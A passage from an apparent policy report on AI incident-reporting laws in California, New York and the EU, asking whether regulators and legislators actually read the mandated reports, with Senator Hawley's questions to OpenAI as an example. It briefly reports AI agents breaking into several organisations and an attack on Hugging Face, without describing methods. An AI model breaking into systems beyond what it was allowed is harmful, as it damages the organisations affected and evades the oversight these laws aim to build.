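Outsiders cannot yet tell whether regulators closely study the incident reports that AI developers must file. California's law has applied since January 2026, but the state keeps the reports out of public records, and no regulator appears to have published an account of how it has handled one. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

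California's first yearly summary may not show whether mandated reports make leaders absorb risk information. It will cover the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, but the law does not require the office to state how long its reviews took or what it did next. If the definition excludes cases like the Medicare breach, the summary could also describe very few incidents in a year when AI agents broke into several organisations. A legislator who doubted the dangers could find the low number reassuring, although it might only reflect a narrow definition.

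Some legislators have asked their own questions instead. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and asked for answers by 1 October. He has more reason to read the replies than someone who receives a routine summary, because he chose the questions, for an investigation that a Senate subcommittee planned to open. But a senator who suspects a company of recklessness is likely to ask about its failures, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may not ask anything. LaCasse reports that House Democrats were also considering a select committee on AI before the midterms. Such a committee could subpoena reports that a company or regulator preferred to keep private, and its members from both parties could question the people who wrote them.
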